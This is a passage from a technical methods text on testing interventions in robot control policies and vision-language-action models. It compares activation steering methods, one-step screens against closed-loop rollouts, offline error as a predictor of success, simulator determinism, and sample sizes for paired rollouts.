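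At full strength the rat trots, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. The trot persists until k falls to about 0.35, and by about 0.1 the rat bounds, moving its left and right legs together. At k = 0 the gait matches that of mice without these cells. A researcher who tested only k = 0.5 would conclude that the cells don't affect the gait. Testing only k = 0 would reveal the effect, but not that the rat can lose more than half of the cells' activity without changing gait.

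Competition between two signals can produce such a threshold. Suppose the V0 cells push the legs to alternate with a strength of 5k, while other cells push them to move together with a strength of 1. Alternation wins until k drops below 0.2, and then the gait switches. (The numbers are invented, but the researchers similarly suggest that removing the V0 cells leaves a third type, V3, unopposed.)

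Setting V3 activity to zero left the trot intact, but V3 activity in this model is low during a trot and rises with speed, so there was less to remove. The same ablation at a bounding speed might give a different result. The researchers also wired these cell types in by hand and kept their connections fixed during training, so the experiment shows that a known circuit keeps its function when it drives a body, not that training gave these cells their roles.

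Strength sweeps in VLAs reveal similar thresholds. When Jin and colleagues varied α between 0 and 1 in π0.5's action expert, success on long tasks rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range. A continuous measure shows more. They scaled another feature while the robot placed a bowl on a stove, and compared how high the bowl rose with its height in a rollout from the same start without the edit:

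| Scale α | Change in lift | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

Halving the feature had almost no effect, removing it prevented the lift, and doubling it raised the bowl no higher than multiplying the feature by 1.5 did. A straight line through any two of these points would predict the others badly. A sweep should therefore include complete removal, small changes in both directions, and several values near any threshold. Sweeping is also safer on hardware, because the researcher can increase the strength gradually and stop before the arm becomes unstable.

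### Constant clamps

Häon and colleagues used one of the simplest forms of steering, which holds chosen neurons at a constant value throughout a rollout. A feed-forward layer in a transformer adds up fixed vectors wᵢ, each weighted by a neuron's activation fᵢ. Häon and colleagues picked neurons whose vectors favour words such as "fast" or "up" when read through the model's vocabulary, and set their activations to a constant α. The layer's output then changes by

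the sum of (α − fᵢ) wᵢ over the chosen neurons.

The size of the change differs from step to step because fᵢ varies. A clamp also stops the neurons from responding to anything the robot sees, so it combines a push in one direction with an ablation.

The OpenVLA experiments used clusters of 10 and 20 neurons, with α between 2 and 20. Clamping "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 27.7% further on average than clamping "slow" ones. Clamping "up" neurons moved the hand by an average of 0.007 simulator units in the early layers, 0.086 in the late layers and 0.098 across all layers. The method has not transferred reliably. When Jin and colleagues applied it to colour words on a physical robot running π0.5, with ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors.

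### Edits that respond to the rollout

A constant clamp pushes just as hard when the robot is inserting a cup into a microwave as when it is crossing open space. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, replace the constant with a feedback controller. At each step it measures the error e(t), the target height or speed minus the current one, and sets the clamp to

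α(t) = K₁ e(t) + K₂ × (sum of all errors so far) + K₃ [e(t) − e(t−1)],

within limits of 0 and 20. This is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The integral term keeps strengthening the edit while an error remains, so it can overcome compensation by the policy. The strength it settles at then gives some indication of how much the policy compensates.

Babu and colleagues also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning. It sets each neuron separately, and its reward combines the height or speed with success on the task. They tested both controllers on ten neurons in OpenVLA. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the results for speed were:

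| Method | Average speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant clamp at 5 | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Constant clamp at 10 | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Constant clamp at 20 | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback improves the trade-off between steering and success, but on LIBERO their controllers left the average speed at its unedited level, despite a target of 30 centimetres per second. They point out that pauses during grasping lower the average, but their measure of speed during fast motion did not rise under either controller. The results for average height were similar. A weak constant clamp preserved success about as well as the PID controller, so a fair test would compare each controller with a constant of the same average strength. On another benchmark,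 BridgeData V2, the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, and success rose from 40% to 48.9%.

A researcher can also base the correction on a reading inside the network. Suppose a linear probe estimates some quantity, such as the hand's height, as w · h + b. The smallest change to h that brings this estimate to a target p is

Δh = (p − w · h − b) w / ‖w‖².

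Buurmeijer and colleagues found that linear interventions derived from optimal control could steer π0.5 without destroying its ability to act in closed loop. But correcting an internal estimate doesn't guarantee that the body will move to match. In the cart example, adding 0.5 to the policy's estimate of the cart's position moved the cart in the negative direction.

Das and colleagues learn the whole correction by reinforcement learning. Their intact policy flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals past obstacles and other robots. A small second network observes the situation at each step and edits selected features of a sparse autoencoder:

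zᵢ′ = mᵢ(t) zᵢ + cᵢ(t),

where mᵢ lies between 0.5 and 10 and cᵢ between −0.1 and 0.1. One task was to keep groups of four robots in a square. The formation error is the average relative deviation of the distances between robots from those in the target square, over 1,000 layouts:

| Edit | Formation error | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Constant push along one feature | 0.466 | 22.3% |
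| Learned scaling only | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Learned offset only | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned scaling and offset | 0.086 | 98.5% |

Scaling alone may have so little effect because it can't activate a feature whose value is zero, whereas an offset can. The table doesn't isolate the benefit of adjusting the edit over time, because the constant push used one feature and no reinforcement learning.

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It edits one feature per task, chosen because its activity rises and falls differently in successful and failed rollouts. It describes that activity by how often three successive values occur in each of their six possible orders, such as low–high–middle, so rollouts can be compared without aligning them step by step. During a new rollout, it edits the feature only if there is enough history to judge and that history looks more like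 failure than success. It then chooses the edit strength predicted to bring the pattern closest to success.

On nine simulated tasks with π0.5, this raised average success from 69.0% to 77.7%. Fixing the strength at 1 or 2, while keeping the same feature and the same rule for when to edit, gave 75.8% and 75.7%. Timing appeared to matter more than the choice of strength. On another benchmark, the full method raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%, while editing without the timing rules gave 22.4% and waiting a fixed 10 or 20 decisions gave about 25%.

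Yu and colleagues likewise leave the activation unchanged unless a learned selector chooses one of eight learned corrections. They call these corrections patches, although they don't come from a donor. Average success on four tasks rose from 49.5% to 60.5%. The same architecture trained only on successful demonstrations averaged 49.25%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

These successes show that certain units can be used to control behaviour, but not that the policy normally uses those units for that behaviour. For example, Das and colleagues added surveillance cameras to the quadrotors' room and trained the second network to avoid them, which cut sightings from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode. The intact policy has no camera input and never encountered cameras in training, so the edited features can't have been its mechanism for avoiding them. The second network determined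 where the quadrotors flew and steered them by editing those features.

Evidence that a policy normally uses a feature to produce a behaviour has to come from the policy's own activity. The feature should vary with the behaviour in unedited rollouts, and holding it at an ordinary value should weaken that behaviour more than others. Even a feature that has a convincing effect when amplified may have that effect only in a particular context. When Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature that had raised the bowl instead made it rise 4.1 centimetres less on average than without the edit.

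## Screening with one-step tests, and how well they predict rollouts

A policy may contain thousands of neurons or features, and testing each one in rollouts at several strengths and timings takes too much computation. Researchers therefore screen candidates with one-step tests at recorded states and keep rollouts for the most promising ones. One-step tests need much less computation. Six interventions at 252 recorded states take 1,512 passes through the network, while a single 12-second rollout at 50 steps a second takes 600 passes plus the simulation. But a screen is useful only if the candidates it rejects don't matter in rollouts, and feedback makes that hard to guarantee.

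### The procedure and its four outcomes

A screen has five steps:

1. Run the intact policy and save everything needed to reproduce each action: the observation, the instruction, the memory and the noise sample.
2. Choose states from every phase of the task, including the moments before contact and, for a walking robot, recoveries from pushes.
3. At each state, compute the action with and without the intervention, using the same memory and noise. Record the change in the action and in the memory passed to the next step.
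4. Compare these changes with a baseline, such as the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction.
5. Run rollouts for the candidates with the largest effects and for a random sample of the rest.

Without the random sample in step 5, researchers won't know what the screen missed. They should look at each candidate's largest effect and its effect in each phase, as well as its average. If a component acts only during the 5 steps of a grasp in a 200-step task, averaging over the whole task makes its effect look 40 times smaller.

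Each candidate that goes on to rollouts then falls into one of four groups:

| One-step effect | Rollout effect | Possible readings | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The component does little in this task, or later layers make up for its loss | Repeat both tests with a push or a harder start |
| Small | Large | Small changes built up, the response to deviations changed, or the robot reached states missing from the recordings | Repeat the one-step test at states from the intervened rollout |
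| Large | Small | Feedback corrected the change, or the task tolerates it | Look for a lasting shift in position, or repeat with less margin for error |
| Large | Large | The policy relies on the component, or the edit disrupted the network in general | Compare with a random edit of the same size |

The thresholds for "small" and "large" have to be set before the rollouts, like the primary measure.

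### When no change in one step means no change in a rollout

A one-step screen guarantees the result of a rollout in only one case. If the intervention changes neither the action nor the memory at any step of the intact rollout, the intervened rollout will be identical, provided that the simulator is deterministic and both runs use the same start state, noise and disturbances. Both policies output the same action in the first state, so they reach the same second state with the same memory, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Only states on the intact path need checking, because the intervened policy never leaves it.

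The change must be exactly zero, because the loop may amplify even a change of 0.001. The result covers only the start states and disturbances in the recorded rollouts.

Guan and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions with their simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A recurrent core of 3,609 units, which holds the motor state, receives 82 numbers describing the body, the command and the previous action. It then sets targets for 15 leg and waist joints. A separate branch with its own memory processes depth images and passes 128 numbers to the core. Guan and colleagues saved every 50th step of 21 rollouts, made six substitutions at each of these 252 states, and recorded the largest change in any of the 15 outputs:

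| Substitution | Largest change in the action |
|---|---|
| Three artificial depth inputs | 0 at every state |
| Memory of the depth branch set to zero | 0 at every state |
| Body, command and previous action set to zero | Median 1.507 |
| Motor state set to zero | Median 2.436, leaving out first steps |

The depth branch's output was zero at all 37,785 control steps of 63 intact rollouts, so deleting that output would have left all 63 rollouts unchanged in a deterministic simulator.

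The evidence about the depth images themselves is weaker. The branch received the same constant input throughout the rollouts, and the researchers tried each substitute for only one step at a time. A lasting depth signal could build up in the branch's memory and reach the core later, and comparing current actions would not reveal this. The sample could also have missed rare exceptions. If 252 independently chosen states show no change, up to 1.2% of all states could still show one (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size), or about 7 steps in a 600-step rollout. The true limit is higher because states from the same rollout resemble one another.

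For the motor state, the screen and the rollouts agree. When the researchers reset this state before every step, all 21 runs failed after 1.14 to 1.30 seconds. The reset removes everything the core carries over from one step to the next, so the test shows that walking depends on this memory but not which part of it matters.

In the same experiment, the one-step score depends heavily on which states are tested. Every run starts with the motor state at zero, so resetting it at the first step changes nothing. A screen that used only first steps would have given a score of exactly zero to the intervention that made every run fail.

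### First-step patching in three vision-language-action models

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes a screen that used only the first step of each episode, when both objects are in view and the robot is in the same pose in the donor and recipient runs. A clean comparison would be much harder to build later in the episode.

The study covers π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, three VLAs in which the action expert reads from every layer of the vision-language part. The researchers replaced what the expert read at one layer or at three neighbouring layers, without changing the vision-language part's own computation. They measured the result with the normalised projection E, which is 1 when the predicted hand path moves all the way to the path for the other object.

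Three comparisons helped them work out what kind of information the patch carried. Suppose the recipient sees an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and its instruction is to pick up the apple. The last three columns give the predicted reach if the patch carries only that kind of information:

| Donor run | Layout of the scene | Requested object | Target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects swapped, banana requested | Right | Right | Left |
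| B: same scene, banana requested | Left | Right | Right |
| C: objects swapped, apple requested | Right | Left | Right |

In comparison A, the donor's banana is on the left, in the same position as the recipient's apple, so a patch that carries the target location leaves the reach unchanged. If the patch carries the word "banana" instead, the hand goes to the recipient's banana on the right.

The results match the last column. In comparison A, E never exceeded 0.022 in size at any layer of any model. In B and C, the effect was concentrated in a narrow band of layers. Patching layer 24 of MolmoBot produced more than half of the full shift, and patching three layers around it produced close to 70%. The most effective three-layer patch produced over 70% of the full shift in π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

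A patch that carried both the layout and the requested object could also leave the reach unchanged in A, if the action expert combined the two. Patching separate groups of tokens inside the vision-language part gave evidence against this explanation. At the same layers, these patches gave an E of at most 0.05 in A and between 0.42 and 0.88 in B and C. In earlier layers, image tokens carried the layout and the noun in the instruction carried the requested object.

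The researchers then removed most of the connections between MolmoBot's two parts and tested the resulting policies on complete tasks. Each policy attempted the same 3,000 simulated episodes:

| Layers that the action expert reads | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | From scratch | 46.7% |
| 24 | From scratch | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | Released model, fine-tuned | 45.1% |
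| 24 | Released model, fine-tuned | 44.5% |
| 12 | Released model, fine-tuned | 17.8% |

The first two policies are practically equal, given the 1.7-point margin of error on each average. The fair comparison for the layer-12 control is the fine-tuned layer-24 policy, which also had 50,000 steps of extra training. The gap of almost 27 points between them shows that the screen found a much better layer than an arbitrary choice would have. A control at a late layer outside the band, such as layer 30, would have been a stricter test, because layer 12 may do badly just because it is too early in the network.

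The retraining seriously complicates any causal claim about the released MolmoBot, because training can move information into whatever connections remain. The results show that the band is sufficient for a policy trained to use it, but not that the released policy doesn't use the other 33 connections while it grasps or places an object. Testing that would require cutting those connections in the released policy and running it without further training.

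On a physical robot, the researchers masked all of π0.5's connections except those at layers 14 to 16. The masked policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the original in 64. Masking is closer to an intervention than retraining is, but with only 100 trials per policy, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate is about −10 to +16 points. The policies also seem to have behaved differently. Successful trials typically took 26.5 seconds with the masked policy and 34.9 with the original, although masking barely changes the speed of computation. *Causal Analysis* attributes this to how the masked policy carries out the task. If so, the masked connections did affect the robot's movements, and neither the first-step test nor the success rate showed that effect.

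### Accurate reconstructions that make a policy fail

Some screens measure only how well an edit preserves the activations, without checking the resulting action. For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions that had an R² above 0.95, the policy failed in almost every rollout.

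For example, suppose an activation has two components with variances of 95 and 5, and the action depends only on the second. A reconstruction that copies the first component and replaces the second with its average has an R² of 0.95, but it removes all the variation the action depends on.

In π0.5, the loss came from averaging the activations over the 50 positions in an action chunk, which removes the differences between positions. According to Grant and colleagues, π0.5 needs those differences to distinguish between approaching an object, handling it, and finishing the task. The high R² was accurate, but only for the averaged activations, which no longer contained those differences.

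Grant and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on each position separately with autoencoders trained on the mean. The table gives success when the reconstruction replaces the original activation:

| Model | Separate positions | Mean over positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

No rule about averaging holds for all five models, so a reconstruction method that works in one VLA needs to be retested in the next. A third type of autoencoder, trained to give neighbouring time steps similar features, reached an R² of at least 0.97 in π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T but lowered success in every model tested. A residual-preserving edit, which keeps the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, removed the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT.

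A one-step action test would probably have exposed the worst of these reconstructions with little compute. R² is useful for rejecting poor autoencoders, but a control rollout that uses the reconstruction alone is needed even when R² is high.

### Protection that disappears in closed loop

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a policy is robust because a one-step effect is small. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied policies that receive a noisy reading of an object's position. The experiments change this input rather than an internal activation, but they also test whether effects measured on recorded states predict effects in rollouts.

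The policies learned two simulated tasks, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg, from human demonstrations with noise added to the object's position. They learned to rely less on the noisy reading, because the demonstrations contain a second clue. People steer the robot towards the object, so the robot's own position indicates roughly where the object is. Malili calls this clue an anchor. If the anchor's error has variance V and the reading's noise has variance s², the policy follows a change in the reading by a fraction

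α = V / (V + s²).

For example, the diffusion policies trained on the nut task with 12 millimetres of noise behave as if the anchor were accurate to about 6.5 millimetres. The formula gives α = 6.5² / (6.5² + 12²) = 0.23, so a 10-millimetre error in the reading should shift the policy's estimate of the object's position by 2.3 millimetres. To measure α, Malili shifted the reading by 5 millimetres in each direction at recorded states and compared the change in action with that of a policy trained without noise. With V measured at one noise level, the formula predicted α with an average error of 0.025 across ten new combinations of task, policy type and noise level.

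In a rollout, however, the policy moves the robot itself. If the reading is off by 10 millimetres for the whole episode, the robot starts moving towards the wrong place. Its position then suggests that the object is further in that direction, and the anchor drifts towards the false reading. In a simplified version, the anchor at each update equals the policy's previous estimate, which leaves an error of

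δ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

after n updates with a constant offset δ. With α = 0.25 and δ = 10 millimetres, the error is 2.5 millimetres after one update, 7.6 after five and 9.4 after ten.

Malili gives a more general reason why the protection must fail. Until the gripper touches something, a constant error in the reading looks exactly like an object that has moved. A policy that can follow a moved object must therefore follow the error too.

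The rollouts mostly confirmed this. Malili shifted the reading by 10 millimetres throughout each episode and measured where the gripper first closed. Fifteen policies performed the task well enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for a meaningful comparison. In all 15, the gripper's aim shifted more than predicted from α. Eight followed the false reading almost completely, and the other seven followed it partly. When the object really moved, three of those seven followed it only 60% to 81% of the way, so they kept some protection against the false reading but also missed the object.

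In one case from the same study, α predicted rollouts well. For diffusion policies on the can task, success fell along with α, from 100% for policies trained without noise to 22% for those trained with the most. Malili fitted a curve to these results, trained policies at two new noise levels and predicted their success before running them. The predicted rates were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the measured rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. A curve based only on the amount of training noise would have done equally well, so α may not be the cause of the failures. Still, the one-step measurement gave accurate predictions once Malili had calibrated it on rollouts of similar policies. Without that calibration, a low α would have suggested robustness, although the policies with the lowest α failed most often.

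### Offline action error as a predictor of success

Roboticists have long used a measure similar to the one-step effect called offline action error, which compares a policy's actions with a demonstrator's on recordings kept out of training. Studies of this measure include far more policies than intervention studies do, but the policies differ in their training rather than in an edit to their activations. Most of these studies report the correlation between error and success, which is ideally −1 because lower error should go with higher success.

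Error measured on recordings can't reveal a failure that never occurs in them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared offline error with 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm that picks up a ball and drops it into a basket. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation across policy types was +0.90, meaning that types with lower error tended to do worse. The type with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, because in 96% of them the arm never left its starting position. Demonstrators always move eventually, so the recordings contain no example of this failure. A policy that stays still even scores well on the idle frames at the start of a demonstration, where staying still is the correct action.

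SmolVLA had the same problem in 47% of its rollouts. Among the rollouts in which the arm moved, its offline error correlated with success at −0.81. Offline error was therefore informative about success on the part of the task that the recordings covered.

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, found a similar limit with a five-fingered robotic hand that plugs in a network cable. They trained 281 policies, ran about 1,700 trials and computed 67 offline measures. None of the measures correlated with success at grasping. They think this is because grasps fail at first contact, which recorded observations don't reproduce. For insertion, five measures of how smooth and direct the predicted motion was had correlations with success between −0.70 and −0.80. This held only among 21 versions of one type of policy, and the five measures were so closely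 related that they amount to a single score.

How well the error predicts success also depends on which moments it covers. When a robot carries a bottle across a table, many paths are equally good, so a policy can differ greatly from the demonstrator without doing any harm, but a small error at the neck of the bottle can ruin the grasp. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to mark the segments of each recording where accuracy matters, such as grasps and insertions. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between ordinary squared error and success was −0.61. Counting only the marked segments strengthened it to −0.78. Also processing the predictions as the robot would during a rollout, and allowing for small differences in timing, strengthened it to −0.87.

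Huang and colleagues' method gave inconsistent results on physical robots when different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. For unplugging a cable in new environments, the correlation had the wrong sign (+0.40), although only four policies were involved. The score also penalises a policy that solves the task in a valid way that the demonstrations don't include.

Offline error seems to predict rollout success most reliably when the policies differ greatly in quality. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 versions of one architecture on 23 simulated kitchen tasks and evaluated them in about 350,000 episodes. Increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 2,900 roughly halved the action error and raised success by 33 to 39 points. Smaller reductions in error predicted success less reliably. With 300 demonstrations per task, moving from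 the smallest model to a medium-sized one cut the error by 13% and raised success by 7 points. With 2,900 demonstrations, the same change cut the error by 23% but raised success by only 6 points.

Cowling found that offline error gave no useful signal about rollouts among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. For SmolVLA, offline error differed by about 1% between such policies, but the arm moved in anywhere from 2 to 10 of 10 rollouts. Ranking interventions within one policy is probably closer to this case than to comparing models trained on 50 and 2,900 demonstrations.

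For diffusion and flow policies, the training loss is a worse guide to rollout performance than the action error. In Cowling's experiments, the loss on unseen demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the resulting actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network repairs a corrupted action at every noise level, but the robot executes only the final denoised action. Screens for these policies should therefore compare final actions rather than losses.

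A longer offline test isn't necessarily more realistic. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, tested six methods for estimating a simulated wheeled robot's position. When each method processed a recorded run with the usual sensor corrections, its error had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the robot's closed-loop tracking error, so methods that were more accurate offline also tended to give better tracking. When each method had to predict 20 steps without corrections from landmarks, the correlation fell to 0.77, and the method that looked best offline was not the best in closed loop in 18 of 24 sensing conditions. These are position estimators rather than edited policies, but the result suggests that a longer test needs to include the feedback the robot will have.

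### When a screen can be trusted

A screen can rule out a component only if intervening on it leaves the action and memory exactly unchanged at every step, and only for the rollouts checked. Otherwise, a low score is a reason to test the component later, but it doesn't show that the component is unimportant. In the ANYmal quadruped, for example, a screen based on gradients of a single joint's torque missed five of the seven neurons that mattered most for recovery.

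A screen is more reliable for ranking candidates when they are all in the same policy and the edits are of the same kind. The recorded states should include situations where the robot is likely to fail. The measure should use the action the robot would execute, with separate results for critical moments such as a grasp. Results from the first step of an episode may not hold later, especially in a policy with memory.

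Even then, the researcher has to estimate how often the screen misses features with large rollout effects. Suppose the screen ranks 200 features, and the researcher tests the top 20 in rollouts along with 20 chosen at random from the other 180. If 2 of the random 20 have large rollout effects, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 18 features. If none do, the 95% upper confidence bound on the number missed is still above 20. The random sample therefore has to be fairly large before the researcher can conclude that the low-ranked features don't matter.

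In simulation, short rollouts can serve as a second screen. The researcher restores the simulator to a recorded state, runs the intact and intervened policies for about a second, and compares the results. At 50 steps a second, a one-second run takes 50 steps, a twelfth of a 12-second rollout, and still lets feedback act. The run should be long enough for the expected failure to develop, or the measure sensitive enough to detect its early signs. In Guan and colleagues' reset experiment, a one-second run would have ended before any of the falls, so the researcher would have had to measure the body's tilt or height instead of counting falls.

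## Running paired rollouts: conditions, seeds and sample size

Short simulated runs can narrow down the candidates, but the final comparison needs complete rollouts. The researcher first chooses the test conditions and seeds, then measures how much identical rollouts differ and uses that to work out how many pairs to run. The researcher makes these decisions, and chooses the primary measure, before running the first rollout with the intervention.

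### Conditions that leave room for an effect

Success rates say little near 0% or 100%, so the task should be moderately hard for the intact policy. Suppose an attempt succeeds whenever a normally distributed safety margin stays above zero, and a lesion lowers that margin by half a standard deviation. The table shows the effect at four levels of difficulty, and its last column gives the rollouts per policy needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, without pairing:

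| Intact success | Success with the lesion | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.6% | about 590 |
| 90% | 78.3% | about 150 |
| 50% | 30.9% | about 100 |
| 10% | 3.7% | about 250 |

The researcher can set the difficulty by running a pilot with the intact policy alone, for example widening the block or strengthening the pushes until the policy succeeds in 50% to 90% of rollouts. The pilot rollouts shouldn't also serve as the baseline. If the researcher keeps only the start states from which the policy succeeded, some of those successes will have been luck, and the same policy will appear to do worse on a second run.

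Start states should cover the range the policy met in training. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. Its standard test always places the blocks in the same positions. When they drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. Drawing new task sequences from the benchmark's own generator hardly changed the score. More episodes of the standard test would therefore not have revealed the weakness.

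The conditions also need to include disturbances that could reveal a lesion's hidden effect, as the sideways push did for the ANYmal's roll-rate input. For an arm, the researcher can move the object during the reach or start the hand off to one side. Undisturbed and disturbed rollouts each need their own sample size, because an average over both can hide an effect that appears in only one. The horizon must be long enough for a failure to develop and, if the test includes a push, for the robot to recover.

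### Pairing by start state, disturbance and noise

Sharing start states, seeds, disturbances and action noise between the two rollouts of a pair is a technique that statisticians call common random numbers. It works because

variance of (Y′ − Y) = variance of Y′ + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of Y′ and Y,

where Y and Y′ are the outcomes of the two rollouts. If walking distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre under both policies and the paired distances have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is 0.4 instead of 2. The experiment then needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

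Two rollouts that start from the same seed can still receive different random numbers. If the policy and the simulator draw from one stream, and the intervened policy replans once more than the intact one, it uses up a number intended for the next push and changes every later draw. Separate streams for pushes, sensor noise and action noise prevent this. Numbering the draws within each stream also helps, because the twelfth decision then uses the same noise in both rollouts even if it comes at a different time.

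Pairing weakens after the first contact that differs between the two rollouts. Once a foot lands one control step early in one of them, the robots are in different states, and a push at the same time reaches them at different points in the gait cycle. The ANYmal's recovery rate depended strongly on that point, so a lesion that only shifts step timing could look like one that impairs recovery. Triggering the push at the same gait phase in both rollouts distinguishes the two effects. Weaker pairing reduces the gain in precision but doesn't bias the comparison, because each rollout is still a fair sample of its own policy's behaviour.

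### The simulator's noise floor

Two intact rollouts with identical settings can also diverge. Computers round each sum, so the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that a fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee identical runs in the Isaac Gym simulator.

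*PhysLDM* (2026) separates this rounding error, which is harmless by itself, from the chaotic motion that amplifies it. With the growth factor of 1.05 per step used earlier, a difference of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre grows to a millimetre after 189 steps, or just under four seconds at 50 steps a second. Contact can speed up this growth considerably.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, measured the drift in seven GPU simulators. A steel ball rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and the measurement compares where the cubes are after five seconds. Each run contained 16 copies of the scene, and each simulator did ten runs with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness. The table gives the average distance between matched cubes:

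| Simulator | Between copies in one run | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MJX | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 cm | 0.00 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 cm | 1.39 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Madrona | 32.53 cm | 11.47 cm |

Given these results, the two rollouts of a pair should occupy the same position in two separate runs in Isaac Lab, but run side by side in MuJoCo Playground. The figures come from one scene on one GPU, and the measure matches each cube to whichever cube ended up nearby, so individual cubes may have drifted further than measured. Researchers should therefore repeat the check with their own robot and task.

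The check is to run the intact policy twice from every planned start, with everything shared between the two runs. The second run can pass through the intervention code with an edit that changes nothing, which also tests the code. Perfectly reproducible runs will never disagree, while unrelated runs will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs if the policy succeeds 90% of the time from every start. A disagreement rate of 4% would mean that pairing still removes most of the noise, and that about 2% of pairs would change from failure to success without any intervention.

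### How many pairs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Without pairing, the number of rollouts per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196,

or 392 in total.

With pairing, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. Call a pair lost if only the intact policy succeeds, and gained if only the intervened policy does. If the intervention has no effect, lost and gained pairs are equally likely. Let L and G be the expected shares of lost and gained pairs. The number of pairs needed is then

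n = [1.96 √(L + G) + 0.84 √(L + G − (L − G)²)]² / (L − G)².

The fall from 90% to 80% fixes L − G at 10%, but the sample size also depends on how many pairs are gained:

| Lost pairs | Gained pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | about 76 |
| 12% | 2% | about 108 |
| 15% | 5% | about 155 |
| 18% | 8% | about 202 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two outcomes in each pair were unrelated, in which case pairing saves no rollouts. In the second row, 108 pairs require 216 rollouts, a little over half the unpaired total. A typical result would be 13 lost pairs and 2 gained, which gives an exact p-value of 0.007. The smallest result that can reach the 5% level is six lost pairs with none gained.

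A report of the results should give the numbers of lost and gained pairs as well as the two success rates. With 100 pairs, a fall from 90 successes to 80 could come from 10 lost pairs and none gained (p = 0.002) or from 20 lost and 10 gained (p = 0.10). Readers usually can't tell from published success rates which of these happened. Using only those rates, Jiang and colleagues could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the record scores claimed on the LIBERO benchmark.

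Running 50 episodes per policy is common, but it gives wide confidence intervals. The 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) is 79% to 96% for 45 successes in 50, and 67% to 89% for 40 in 50. Without pairing, the interval for the change from 45 successes to 40 runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 4.

No successes in 25 attempts is also weak evidence that a policy can't succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13.3%, which rules out a success rate of 20% but not one of 10%. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time fails all 25 attempts in about 7% of experiments, and one that succeeds 5% of the time does so in 28%. The interval applies only to the kind of start tested, and results from a single kind can be misleading, as π0.5's cluster of failures on one range of seeds shows.

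### Repeated episodes from the same layout

All of these calculations assume independent pairs. If a policy fails because a cup stands slightly out of reach, it will probably fail every time the cup stands there, and fifty repeats say little about other positions. With m episodes per layout and a correlation r between outcomes from the same layout, n episodes carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) r]

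independent ones.

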